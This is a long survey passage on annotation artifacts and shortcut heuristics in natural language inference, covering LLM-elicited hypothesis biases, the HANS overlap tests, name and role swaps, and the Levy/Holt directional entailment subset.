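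In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) replaced SNLI's human writers with three language models. Each model received SNLI's instructions, including the sample answers, and wrote new hypotheses for a third of the training premises, producing about 134,000 training pairs. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each set by hand, then trained two hypothesis-only classifiers on each set, Naive Bayes and BERT, a neural network pretrained on a large amount of text.

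| Writer | Labels judged correct | Naive Bayes | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's crowd workers | 92.7% | 64% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.7% | 80% | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 89.7% | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 92% | 96% |

All three models left stronger cues than the crowd workers had. GPT-4 had the most accurate labels and also the most predictable ones.

The hypotheses these models write show familiar patterns. For "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", GPT-4 wrote "People are outdoors" as the entailment and "Two women are swimming in a pool" as the contradiction. "Swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of its contradictions, over a fifth of them. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" more than 10,000 times. Among Llama's hypotheses, all 4,092 that contain "Someone" are neutral, and 92% of those that mention a celebrity are contradictions.

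The label cues in the language models' text were also concentrated in fewer words. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), a longer version of the study, reports that a Naive Bayes classifier can exceed 60% accuracy on any of the three generated datasets using only ten words. On SNLI, which reflects the habits of thousands of writers, ten words barely beat always guessing the most common label.

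The models' hypotheses share few words with the originals in SNLI, which suggests that the models did not simply reproduce the dataset from memory. They may still have picked up human habits from their training text, and some giveaway words, such as "couch" and "catch", appear in the sample answers. But the experiment does show that artifacts don't require a tired or hurried person. A BERT classifier trained on the crowd's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's and 72% on the crowd's own, so people and GPT-4 were responding to the request in similar ways.

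A language model can also write hypotheses that reveal less about the label if the procedure is different. In *WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022), GPT-3 wrote both the premise and the hypothesis, imitating groups of difficult MultiNLI examples, and people then chose the label. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on the same amount of MultiNLI data. The filtering for difficult items may account for part of that difference. The annotators could also revise the sentences, and in pilot runs, those who revised freely often reintroduced the familiar artifacts.

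## 2019: Errors caused by word and name overlap

A model can use both the premise and the hypothesis without making the intended inference. It can answer "entailment" whenever most of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. In 2019, two research teams wrote test items for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

### Why overlap predicts entailment

Workers could write an entailed hypothesis by cutting words from the premise, whereas a false or uncertain sentence usually needs a new word. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted the pairs in MultiNLI's training set whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The premise entails the hypothesis in 2,158 of them and doesn't in 261, so always answering "entailment" would be right for 89% of these pairs.

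The 261 exceptions do little to stop a model from learning the shortcut. In 133 of them, only the premise contains a negation, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these by learning a second shortcut about negation. The other 128 include pairs such as "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". MultiNLI has 392,702 training pairs, so a model that got all 128 wrong would lose about 0.03 percentage points of training accuracy.

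### HANS: three rules that usually work

McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around three rules that a model might learn from such data. Each rule is a special case of the one above it in this table.

| Rule | Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is... | Pair on which the rule fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made entirely of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" |
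| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" |
| Constituent | a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" |

A program generated the sentences from templates. One template has the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" and the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]". It produces pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". For each rule, five templates produce pairs on which the rule works and five produce pairs on which it fails. With 1,000 pairs per template, HANS has 30,000 pairs, half of them entailments.

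The team chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, to avoid pairs like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", which a model could reject just because books don't read. They also used only verbs that appear in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training set. HANS has two labels, so "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as "not entailed".

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS without further training. Two of them, the Decomposable Attention Model and the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM), also appeared in the easy-and-hard comparison of 2018. The other two were SPINN, which combines words into phrases by following a diagram of the sentence's grammar, and BERT, one of the best models of the time. The last three columns cover only the pairs on which each rule fails, where random guessing would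 score 50%.

| Model | MultiNLI | Lexical overlap fails | Subsequence fails | Constituent fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

On the pairs where the rules give the right answer, BERT scored between 95% and 99%. It labeled nearly every pair "entailment", as a model that relies on overlap would. The Decomposable Attention Model could hardly have avoided relying on overlap, because it has no information about word order.

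Some HANS sentences are awkward, and people find the dataset harder than MultiNLI. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample, and crowd workers averaged 76%, even after the team excluded the 105 of 200 who missed a control question. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed ones (77%), so difficulty alone doesn't explain the models' lopsided errors.

BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI without having learned that "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't entail "The lawyer visited the doctor". It got every HANS pair of this kind wrong. The HANS results don't show how much of the 84% came from word overlap, because every HANS hypothesis consists entirely of words from its premise, which is true of fewer than 1% of MultiNLI's training pairs.

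That zero was partly due to chance. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI, but on pairs with the subject and object swapped, they ranged from 0% to 66.2%. So MultiNLI scores barely helped identify which copies had learned that word order matters.

BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed. In the HANS paper, McCoy and colleagues point to earlier work in which BERT did well at matching verbs to their subjects, and argue that MultiNLI never made clear how grammar bears on inference. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, found something similar inside BERT and three other language models trained only to predict words. The models' internal representations of "the tiger punched the panther"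 tended to be closer to those of "the panther punched the tiger" than to those of "the panther was punched by the tiger", which means the same thing as the first sentence. People rated the two sentences with the same meaning as more similar. Some components of the models did reliably track who did what, but this information had little influence on the overall representation.

### Adding HANS-like pairs to the training data

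McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new pairs, made from HANS's templates but not included in HANS itself, to MultiNLI's training set, increasing its size by about 8%. BERT's score rose to 100% for all three rules, and its MultiNLI score stayed about the same (84.4%, up from 84.1%). The Decomposable Attention Model still got only 26% of the pairs right where the lexical overlap rule fails, since many of those pairs depend on word order.

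A perfect score on familiar templates could mean only that BERT had memorized them. To check, the team retrained it several times, leaving out six of the 30 kinds of pair each time and testing it on those six. Some of the learning carried over to the omitted kinds. Without HANS-like training, BERT had rejected the inference from "Probably the artists saw the authors" to "The artists saw the authors" only 8% of the time. After training on other kinds of pair, it did so 84% of the time.

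The extra training made BERT worse on some passives. Before it, BERT always recognized that "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors". When the extra training left out pairs like this but included passives whose hypothesis doesn't follow, BERT's score on the omitted kind fell from 100% to 0%. McCoy and colleagues think BERT had learned another shortcut, treating a passive premise as a sign of non-entailment.

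They also used an outside test of comparisons, such as whether "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" entails the same sentence with the animals swapped. On non-entailed pairs, the HANS-like training raised BERT's score from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones, possibly because most HANS sentences are short.

### Changed names and switched roles

Even partial overlap can mislead a model. Mitra, Shrivastava and Baral (2019), in *Understanding Roles and Entities*, report that leading models trained on SNLI predict that "John signed a deal" entails "Peter signed a deal". ESIM predicted with 82% confidence that "John went to the kitchen" entails "Peter went to the kitchen", and with 96% confidence that "Kendall lent Peyton a bicycle" entails "Peyton lent Kendall a bicycle".

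The team built a dataset for each kind of error.

The name-changed dataset has about 94,000 pairs. Many come from simple sentences such as "Mary moved to the hallway", in which a program replaced the name with one of 15 gender-neutral names. If the premise is about Kendall and the hypothesis is about Peyton, the label is "neutral". Others come from longer sentences about cities, countries and people. For example, Dublin defies international pressure in a premise, and Shanghai does so in the hypothesis. The team also changed some dates and numbers, and labeled those pairs by hand.

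The role-switched dataset has about 13,000 pairs. To build it, Mitra and colleagues used a verb database to find verbs like "lend", which have two roles that the same kind of thing can fill. Both the lender and the borrower of a bicycle can be people, so swapping their names gives an equally plausible sentence that the premise doesn't support. Both datasets also include pairs of identical sentences labeled "entailment", so a model can't do well by never predicting entailment.

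The team tested each model after training it on SNLI alone, then again after adding training pairs from the dataset in question.

| Model | Names: SNLI only | Names: with added pairs | Roles: SNLI only | Roles: with added pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 59.3% | 88.4% | 54.6% | 75.1% |
| ESIM | 33.6% | 52.0% | 54.0% | 87.3% |
| BERT | 8.4% | 80.6% | 20.8% | 72.2% |

BERT still labeled 89% of SNLI's test items correctly after the extra training. The team used different gender-neutral names for training and testing, so the gains on names can't come from memorizing particular names.

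The role scores are harder to interpret. "Kendall lent Peyton a bicycle" contains the same words as its swapped version, so a model with no information about word order can't distinguish a swapped pair from an identical one. The Decomposable Attention Model nevertheless reached 75%. It presumably used some other difference between the entailed and neutral pairs, and the other models may have used it too.

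Training on SNLI did little to make models sensitive to names. Kim, Malon and Kadav (2018) point out in *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction* that the dataset contains few named entities because its premises are image captions. Someone captioning a photograph of a stranger will write "a man" rather than "John".

Word representations add to the problem. Models turn each word into a list of numbers, and words used in similar ways get similar lists, so the lists for "John" and "Peter" are nearly the same. ESIM and the Decomposable Attention Model match similar words across the two sentences, so they match "Kendall moved to the hallway" with "Peyton moved to the hallway" almost as well as with itself. Mitra and colleagues modified ESIM so that the matching could also depend on whether two words were spelled the same. With the added training pairs, its score on names rose to 92.6%, compared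 with 52.0% for the original. Without them the change made no difference (33.1%), so ESIM needed both the spelling comparison and training examples in which differences between names mattered.

Kim and colleagues swapped the subject and object in SNLI hypotheses, but many of the results were absurd, such as "A woman is being used by a large umbrella", and a model that saw only the hypothesis labeled 96% of them correctly. They avoided this problem by swapping people's names in FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia. For example, "Lois Lane's name was taken from Lola Lane's name" became "Lola Lane's name was taken from Lois Lane's name". Three models got between 0% and 4% of the swapped claims right before retraining, and the best got 75% right afterwards. These figures are rough because there were only 69 test items.

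These tests change or move a name in only one sentence. Researchers later replaced names in both sentences to check for memorized facts. Mismatched names are rare in Levy/Holt, where the two sentences normally share their arguments.

### How later models do

BERT still fails HANS when trained only on MultiNLI. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), it scored 84% on MultiNLI but 52% on HANS, where it predicted "entailment" for 94.7% of pairs. *UNMASK* (2026) reports 9.5% accuracy on the pairs where lexical overlap does not indicate entailment.

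Large language models can answer from a prompt without training on MultiNLI, but this did not solve the overlap problem at first. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a model with 530 billion parameters scored 51.6% on HANS, and 73.2% once the prompt included enough worked examples.

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested several models on 3,000 HANS pairs per rule. These are scores without worked examples on the pairs where each rule fails:

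| Model | Lexical overlap fails | Subsequence fails | Constituent fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 73.5% | 80.0% |
| Gemini-Pro | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 83.8% | 58.3% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% |

GPT-4 also got about 96% of the entailed pairs right, so it wasn't simply answering "no" more often. Prompting it to reason step by step raised its score to 94% where the constituent rule fails, but lowered it to 61.3% where the subsequence rule fails.

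Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more prone to shortcuts, with or without worked examples in the prompt. Their Llama 2 results support this only with examples. Without them, the 70-billion-parameter version did at least as well as the 7-billion one on all three sets of non-entailed pairs. With three examples, the larger model's score on the non-entailed lexical-overlap pairs fell from 40.7% to 3.6%, possibly because the examples came from MultiNLI, where overlap usually does mean entailment. In *Lost in Inference* (2024), Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues drew examples from the benchmark they were testing and found that even one helped considerably. Larger Llama 3.1 models also did better than smaller ones. Memorized test items are unlikely to explain these results, because the team found almost no HANS text in the training data they checked.

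The most recent HANS score for a leading large model appears to be from June 2025, when Min and colleagues reported 82% for GPT-4o without worked examples, compared with 91% on MultiNLI. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the best ones would probably score higher now. Small models can still be close to chance, as Gemma 3 1B was in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), with a score of 52.3%.

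In late 2025, language models still made errors about who did what in complicated sentences. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) describes a test of this using sentences with nested clauses. On the hardest questions about deeply nested, plausible sentences, a Claude model answered 18.0% correctly without a reasoning step and 58.8% with one.

A model that can use word order doesn't always need it for MultiNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis shuffled the words within each sentence in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026) and measured how much of their above-chance accuracy four open-weight models kept. For example, if guessing scores 33%, a model whose accuracy falls from 89% to 61% keeps half. The models kept 32% to 52% on MultiNLI, but at most 27% on any part of ANLI, a benchmark whose hypotheses people wrote to fool strong models.

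Memorized test items could in principle explain the difference, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also used new pairs, with premises from Wikipedia pages written after September 1, 2026. They removed the nouns from these pairs instead of shuffling the words. All eight language models kept more of their accuracy on pairs written to MultiNLI's instructions than on pairs written to instructions that ruled out the best-known cues in the hypothesis.

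## 2019: Holt's re-annotation and the directional subset

McCoy's team wrote new sentences to expose models that ignore word order, while Holt derived a related test from an existing dataset. Levy and Dagan's annotators had marked about 3,150 pairs as entailments, and Holt asked new annotators about each of these pairs in both directions. Holt originally wanted to fix the labels, many of which looked wrong.

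### An audit of 150 positive labels

Holt randomly sampled 150 pairs that Levy and Dagan's crowd had labeled "entailed" and gave them to three university-educated native English speakers. These experts saw the two relations in each pair in random order, so they couldn't tell which had been the premise. They decided whether the first implied the second, the second implied the first, the two were equivalent, or neither implied the other. Holt took the majority verdict for each pair and then restored the original order.

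| Experts' verdict | Pairs | Share | Original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the premise implies the hypothesis | 42 | 28% | Right |
| Only the hypothesis implies the premise | 49 | 33% | Wrong direction |
| The two are equivalent | 37 | 25% | Right |
| Neither implies the other | 22 | 15% | Wrong |

The crowd had been right about 79 of the 150 pairs, or 53%, with a margin of error of about eight points. The most common error, with 49 of the 71 cases, was getting the direction of the implication wrong. For example, the crowd had accepted that a hormone that promotes sleep induces sleep, but the experts thought the implication ran only the other way. In some pairs, such as "never wrote a symphony" and "composed a symphony", neither phrase implied the other.

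These results are hard to reconcile with Levy and Dagan's own check, in which they agreed with 91.3% of the crowd's positive labels. Levy and Dagan may have accepted any sensible answer to the question, while Holt's experts had to judge whether one relation implied the other. Holt blamed the question format, which he thought screened out unrelated relations well but captured direction poorly.

### Asking about both directions at once

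In the new task, workers judged one pair at a time instead of a question with a list of candidate answers. One item began "If you know that [MATERIAL] is widely used in [MEDICINE]", and the worker had to say whether that was enough to tell that [MATERIAL] is used in [MEDICINE]. The next question swapped the two statements, and Holt randomized which direction came first. The instructions stressed direction and gave several examples of one-way implication. As in Levy and Dagan's task, types such as [MATERIAL] stood in for names.

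Holt was also stricter about who could take part. The job was open only to the top grade of workers on the platform CrowdFlower, fewer than 10% of the total. To qualify, they had to score over 90% on 15 test questions, each with two judgments. Every later page contained another test question, and Holt removed anyone whose accuracy fell below the threshold. The test questions came from a pool of more than 100 on which three experts had all agreed. At least four workers judged each item, and Holt added more where they disagreed. The job took just under two weeks and cost $201 for 6,296 judgments on 3,148 pairs.

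Three experts checked 150 of the re-annotated pairs and agreed with 285 of the 300 judgments, or 95%. Holt presents this as an improvement from 53%, but the 53% covers only "entailed" labels, while the 95% covers both "yes" and "no" answers in both directions. The labels are clearly much better than before, but a one-way pair needs both of its judgments to be correct, and the 15 disagreements could affect up to 15 of the 150 pairs.

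The finished dataset shows little sign that seeing the two directions together nudged workers into accepting one and rejecting the other. About 43% of the re-annotated pairs count as equivalent, compared with 25% in the audit. Crowd workers seem to have accepted inferences in both directions more readily than Holt's experts did. If so, the directional subset is missing some pairs that the experts would have called one-way.

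Holt re-annotated only the pairs that the original crowd had accepted. The roughly 13,200 rejected pairs kept their labels, so any entailments that the crowd missed are still labelled as negatives. Nobody asked annotators about the reverse of these pairs either. *Smoothing Entailment Graphs with Language Models* (2022) describes Levy/Holt as including the inverse of every query, but this is true only of the re-annotated pairs.

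### Building the directional subset

Judgments in both directions sort every re-annotated pair into one of three groups. The examples here adapt those in *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* and use the same two names throughout.

| Pair | Does the first entail the second? | Does the second entail the first? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John shopped in IKEA" / "John went to IKEA" | Yes | No | Keep both orders |
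| "John arrived at IKEA" / "John got to IKEA" | Yes | Yes | Drop as equivalent |
| "John shopped in IKEA" / "John fell ill in IKEA" | No | No | Drop as unrelated |

The pair that remains becomes two test items:

1. Premise "John shopped in IKEA", hypothesis "John went to IKEA": entailed.
2. Premise "John went to IKEA", hypothesis "John shopped in IKEA": not entailed.

McKenna and colleagues print one pair from the development set in both orders. "Geysers are common to New Zealand" entails "Geysers are found in New Zealand", but the reverse item is "not entailed" because a few geysers would be enough to make the "found in" sentence true.

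The directional subset drops equivalent pairs, which a system can get right by recognizing a paraphrase, and unrelated pairs, which it can get right by noticing that the two relations have little to do with each other. In every remaining item the two predicates are closely related, and exactly half the items are entailments.

### Why a symmetric score is at chance

Let s(p, q) be the score that a system gives to the claim that p entails q. The system is symmetric if, for every pair,

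s(p, q) = s(q, p)

If a system gives both orders of a pair the same score, any cut-off for answering "entailed" puts both above it or both below it. Either way, the system gets one item right and the other wrong, so its accuracy is exactly 50%. Its precision is also 50% wherever it accepts anything, because it accepts one false item for every true one, so its normalized AUC is 0%.

Two of the measures that Holt tested show the difference. Both use the pairs of names that occur with each relation in a large collection of text. Suppose the text mentions Sam and Jacob working for Macquarie University, and only Sam tutoring there. Write T(p) for the set of name pairs found with relation p. If every name pair has equal weight, the two measures are:

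DIRT(p, q) = 2 × |T(p) ∩ T(q)| / (|T(p)| + |T(q)|)

Cover(p, q) = |T(p) ∩ T(q)| / |T(p)|

"Tutors at" has one name pair, which is also one of the two for "works for". DIRT is 2/3 in both directions, so it doesn't show which relation implies the other. Cover is higher in the correct direction, at 1/1 from "tutors at" to "works for" and 1/2 in reverse, because everyone who tutors at Macquarie in this text also works for it.

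Holt scored the directional subset slightly differently from most later papers. Holt treated each pair as a single question and took the direction the system scored higher as its answer. A symmetric system scores both directions equally, so it must guess. On the full dataset, Holt used the area under the ROC curve, whereas normalized AUC is based on the precision-recall curve. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a system scores a random true entailment above a random non-entailment, so chance is 0.5 whatever the balance of labels.

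| Method | Full dataset (ROC area) | Directional subset (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| DIRT | 0.7606 | Chance |
| Cover | 0.7805 | 65.5% |
| BInc | 0.7812 | 65.5% |
| ProbE | 0.7915 | 66.1% |
| ProbEL, best version | 0.7944 | 65.8% |
| ProbL, best version | 0.8143 | 67.9% |

The last three are Holt's own methods, which estimate the probability that one relation holds between two things given that another does. ProbE uses only facts found in the text. ProbL also uses a model that predicts which unseen facts are likely to be true, and ProbEL is a compromise between the two that needs less computation than ProbL.

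DIRT gives the same score in both directions, yet on the full dataset it is only 0.02 behind Cover, so a good score there is very weak evidence that a system can tell which way an entailment runs. Cover and BInc have identical accuracies because BInc is the geometric mean of DIRT and Cover. Since DIRT doesn't change with direction, BInc is always higher in whichever direction Cover is higher.

Even the best method chose the wrong direction for almost a third of the pairs, and Holt concluded that the task was far from solved. The ranking of the top methods is less certain, because with about 1,200 pairs each accuracy has a margin of error of nearly three points. Some versions of ProbEL also did worse than Cover, and the lowest of these scored 61.5%.

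### What the pairing cancels

The same argument applies to any feature that stays the same when the premise and hypothesis are swapped. The subset's items about geysers and New Zealand come in pairs, one entailed and one not, so exactly half are entailments, and the names alone don't help a model predict the label. The presence of the same names in both sentences doesn't help either, because it is equally true of both orders. The number of words the sentences share, their combined length and their topic are uninformative for the same reason.

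Holt's dataset has a specific feature: in more than a third of the full dataset, the arguments appear in opposite orders in the two sentences, as in "Jane read the book" and "The book was read by Jane". *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same two formats, with the arguments in either the same order or opposite orders. Systems need to handle argument order correctly, and doing so raised DIRT's score on the full dataset from 0.6921 to 0.7606. In the directional subset, however, a switch in argument order can't predict the label, because arguments that switch between premise and hypothesis also switch in the reverse item.

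Names aren't necessarily balanced across the labels in the full dataset. If one of the original questions was about Ethiopia and received few correct answers, the word "Ethiopia" would become weak evidence for "not entailed".

The cancellation works only if both orders of a pair are in the same split. *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* found some pairs with one order in the training data and the other in the development or test data, and moved both orders into the same split. Otherwise, a model that learned in training that "shopped in" entails "went to" could have an unfair hint about the reverse item in the test.

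The effect of the hypothesis's wording doesn't cancel out. A model that sees only the hypothesis gives a score h(q) when q is the hypothesis and h(p) when p is, and these scores can differ because the sentences differ. If the model tends to score general predicates higher than specific ones, it will beat chance.

The geyser pair shows how a model could learn to do this. "Found in" is the hypothesis of the true item and the premise of the false one. Chen, Feng and Zhao (2023), in *From the One, Judge of the Whole*, also print two Levy/Holt entailments in which a living thing being "native to" or "concentrated in" a place entails that it is "found in" that place. If neither holds in reverse, they follow the same pattern as the geyser pair. A model trained on such items could learn to answer "entailed" whenever the hypothesis contains "found in". Pairing ensures that "found in" occurs equally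 often in true and false items, but it doesn't balance the labels of items with "found in" in the hypothesis.

For the same reason, checking whether the premise contains every word of the hypothesis still works on pairs like "exports tons of rice" and "exports rice". Names can still matter in combination with the predicate, because a model may have memorized one of the two sentences as a fact and not the other. Later researchers measured how much models gain from the remaining cues.

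### Sizes and versions

Papers that cite Levy/Holt disagree on its size. Holt's thesis gives 17,848 items in the abstract and rounds this to 17,000 elsewhere. Nearly all later papers use 18,407, of which 3,916 are entailments. It isn't clear why 17,848 and 18,407 differ. Keeping every old negative and every new judgment would have given about 19,500 items, so some must have been dropped, perhaps as duplicates. *Learning Typed Entailment Graphs with Global Soft Constraints* (Hosseini, Chambers and colleagues, 2018), which Holt co-authored, was already using the re-annotated data the year before Holt submitted the thesis.

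The full set of 18,407 breaks down as follows, with the training and development items in *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference* added together:

| Group | Training and development | Test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way pairs, entailed order | 315 | 892 | 1,207 |
| One-way pairs, reverse order | 315 | 892 | 1,207 |
| Equivalent | 770 | 1,939 | 2,709 |
| Unrelated | 4,086 | 9,198 | 13,284 |
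| All items | 5,486 | 12,921 | 18,407 |

The first two rows are the directional subset, with 630 development items and 1,784 test items. For supervised experiments, researchers split the 630 development items into 502 for training and 128 for development. Guillou, Bijl de Vroe and colleagues (2021) instead tested on all 2,414 items in *Blindness to Modality Helps Entailment Graph Mining*, because their method learned from news text and they had no settings to tune on the development items.

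*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* still used the 1,784-item test set in 2024. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* also tested on the directional subset in 2025.

*Entailment Graph Learning with Textual Entailment and Soft Transitivity* reports results on the standard subset and on a second set of 753 positive and 7,387 negative items. The second set leaves out a test item only if its reverse is also in the dataset with the same label. It therefore keeps items with no reverse, including most of the pairs that Levy and Dagan's crowd workers had rejected. Unlike the standard subset, this set allows a symmetric system to score above chance, because the system can reject many of the negatives by recognizing that the predicates are unrelated.

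The paper's best system has an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.564 on the standard version of the test items and 0.171 on the other version, where only 9% of the items are entailments.

Results on the standard subset can be hard to compare too. Entailment graphs built with Hosseini and colleagues' method score 0.163 in Guillou and colleagues' paper, 0.488 in *Entailment Graph Learning with Textual Entailment and Soft Transitivity*, and 0.535 in Chen and colleagues' 2023 paper. The graphs and test items aren't identical, but most of the spread probably comes from how each team calculated the area under the curve. Chen and colleagues report that the commonly used evaluation script joined the ends of the curve incorrectly, which lowered scores. Comparing two methods is safest when one team has run both.

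The released files are also easy to misread because, as Hosseini and colleagues warn in their notes, each line gives the hypothesis before the premise. Mixing up the columns has no effect on a symmetric system, but on the directional subset, a system that picks the right direction 68% of the time would score 32%.

### Repairing 248 labels

Some contradictions remained after Holt's work. Chen and colleagues found 89 cases where the same pair of predicates counted as an entailment in one item but not in another. In another 159 cases, the labels were not transitive: a entailed b and b entailed c, but a did not entail c. Chen and colleagues suspected that information about the entities in the original questions had influenced the annotators.

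Five annotators judged these 248 pairs again. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The repaired dataset, Levy/Holt-r, has 18,267 items, of which 3,777 are entailments. It has 139 fewer entailments and one fewer negative than before.

The 89 contradictory cases needed attention, although a predicate's meaning can change with its arguments. The case for changing the other 159 is weaker because an entailment in this dataset only has to hold normally. A chain of such entailments can lead to one that doesn't normally hold, even if every label along the way is reasonable.

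Checking for contradictions also misses wrong labels that don't conflict with any other label. For example, Levy/Holt says that "imported from" entails "native to", though horses imported from Australia aren't native there. Chen and colleagues use this entailment as an example without questioning it. In *Entailment Graph Learning with Textual Entailment and Soft Transitivity*, the same team had examined 200 of their system's apparent errors on the full test set and attributed 58 of them to wrong labels. In one, the system was marked wrong for inferring "The lamps are made of metal" from the identical sentence. The sample included only cases where the system and the labels disagreed, so the error rate in the whole dataset should be much lower.

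For their own results on direction, Chen and colleagues used the original directional subset rather than a repaired one.

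## 2022: RoBERTa's high score on the directional subset

Because of Holt's pairing, a system that ignores the order of the two sentences can't beat chance on the directional subset. In *Language Models Are Poor Learners of Directional Inference*, Tianyi Li and three colleagues at the University of Edinburgh trained a small language model that scored a normalized AUC of 82.9% on this subset. A version that never saw the premise reached 48.9%.

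Li's team trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT with more pretraining, using a method Schmitt and Schütze published in 2021. The method puts each pair into a few fixed sentence templates, or prompts, such as "John shopped in IKEA, which means that John went to IKEA", and RoBERTa learns to classify the result as true or false. Swapping the two halves produces a different sentence, so the model can answer differently in each direction.

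While reproducing the method, the team found a bug in the original code. Missing negations had turned two of the five prompts into the reverse of two others, so the model had been trained on contradictory information about direction. Fixing the bug raised the model's score on the full Levy/Holt dataset only from 75.3% to 77.7%, another sign that this score depends little on direction.

### Telling four groups apart

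Li and colleagues sorted Levy/Holt into four groups: one-way entailments, the same pairs in reverse order, paraphrases, and unrelated pairs. For each pairing of groups, they trained a separate copy of RoBERTa to tell them apart. They tried 100 training settings each time and kept the one that did best on the development data. Where both groups have the same label in Levy/Holt, the model had to give higher scores to the group with more similar predicates.

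The "symmetric subset" tests whether a model can separate paraphrases, such as "arrived at" and "got to", from unrelated pairs, such as "shopped in" and "fell ill in". This should be the easier task, but RoBERTa scored 79.1% on it, slightly less than its 82.9% on the directional subset.

RoBERTa did much worse when the two groups were paraphrases and one-way pairs. It scored 26.9% for paraphrases against one-way entailments and 45.8% for paraphrases against reversed pairs.

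The 45.8% score is the harder of these to reconcile with a grasp of direction. To do well here, the model has to accept "John arrived at IKEA, which means that John got to IKEA" and reject "John went to IKEA, which means that John shopped in IKEA". The reversed pairs it must reject are the same ones as in the directional subset, and it had more training data this time, 866 items instead of 502. If it scored 82.9% by working out that going to a shop doesn't imply shopping there, the same skill should have helped here.

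Labeling errors may explain part of the drop. Holt's crowd workers seem to have marked pairs as equivalent too readily, so some of the "paraphrases" are probably one-way pairs, which no model could cleanly separate from the pairs labeled one-way.

### Training on one kind of pair and testing on another

Li's team next tested each trained model on groups it hadn't trained on:

| Training data | Tested on directional subset | Tested on symmetric subset | Tested on full dataset |
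|---|---|---|---|
| Directional subset | 82.9% | 9.9% | 24.7% |
| Symmetric subset | 0.2% | 79.1% | 61.3% |
| Full dataset | 46.4% | 84.8% | 77.7% |

The 0.2% is unsurprising, because a model can label the symmetric subset correctly without attending to order. Entailment holds in both directions for paraphrases and in neither direction for unrelated pairs. A model trained on this subset could have directional knowledge and never learn to use it.

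The 9.9% result is more informative. A model that had learned to judge whether the premise establishes the hypothesis would accept most paraphrases and reject most unrelated pairs, but this model could barely distinguish them. Li and colleagues suggest that either the two kinds of entailment are different tasks for the model, or it had overfitted to the directional subset by learning peculiarities of those items.

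The model trained on the full dataset scores 77.7%, the sort of figure a paper would normally report, but only 46.4% on the directional subset. Its training data included the same 502 directional items used to train the model that scored 82.9%, along with about 3,900 others.

The team repeated the experiment with three more models. Each row here gives results for two trained copies, one for each subset:

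| Model | Directional, tested on directional | Directional, tested on symmetric | Symmetric, tested on directional | Symmetric, tested on symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 82.9% | 9.9% | 0.2% | 79.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 71.1% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 90.1% |
| BERT-base | 75.7% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 67.5% |
| BERT-large | 71.7% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 77.1% |

All four models failed to transfer, but only the two smaller ones showed the oddity that started the investigation, a higher score on the directional subset than on the symmetric one. RoBERTa-large scored 19 points lower on the directional subset. The ranking of the two subsets is therefore weak evidence of a flaw in the data, and the transfer results are stronger.

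### Prompts that can't express direction

To see how much the models used direction, Li and colleagues trained versions that couldn't use it. They added the reverse of every prompt, so that "John shopped in IKEA, which means that John went to IKEA" always came with "John went to IKEA, which means that John shopped in IKEA". The model then got the same input whichever sentence was the premise.

| Model | Paraphrases vs. one-way entailments: ordinary prompts | Same, symmetric prompts | Paraphrases vs. reversed pairs: ordinary prompts | Same, symmetric prompts |
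|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 26.9% | 19.8% | 45.8% | 35.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 43.4% | 33.2% | 59.4% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 5.0% | 3.4% | 17.8% | 11.7% |
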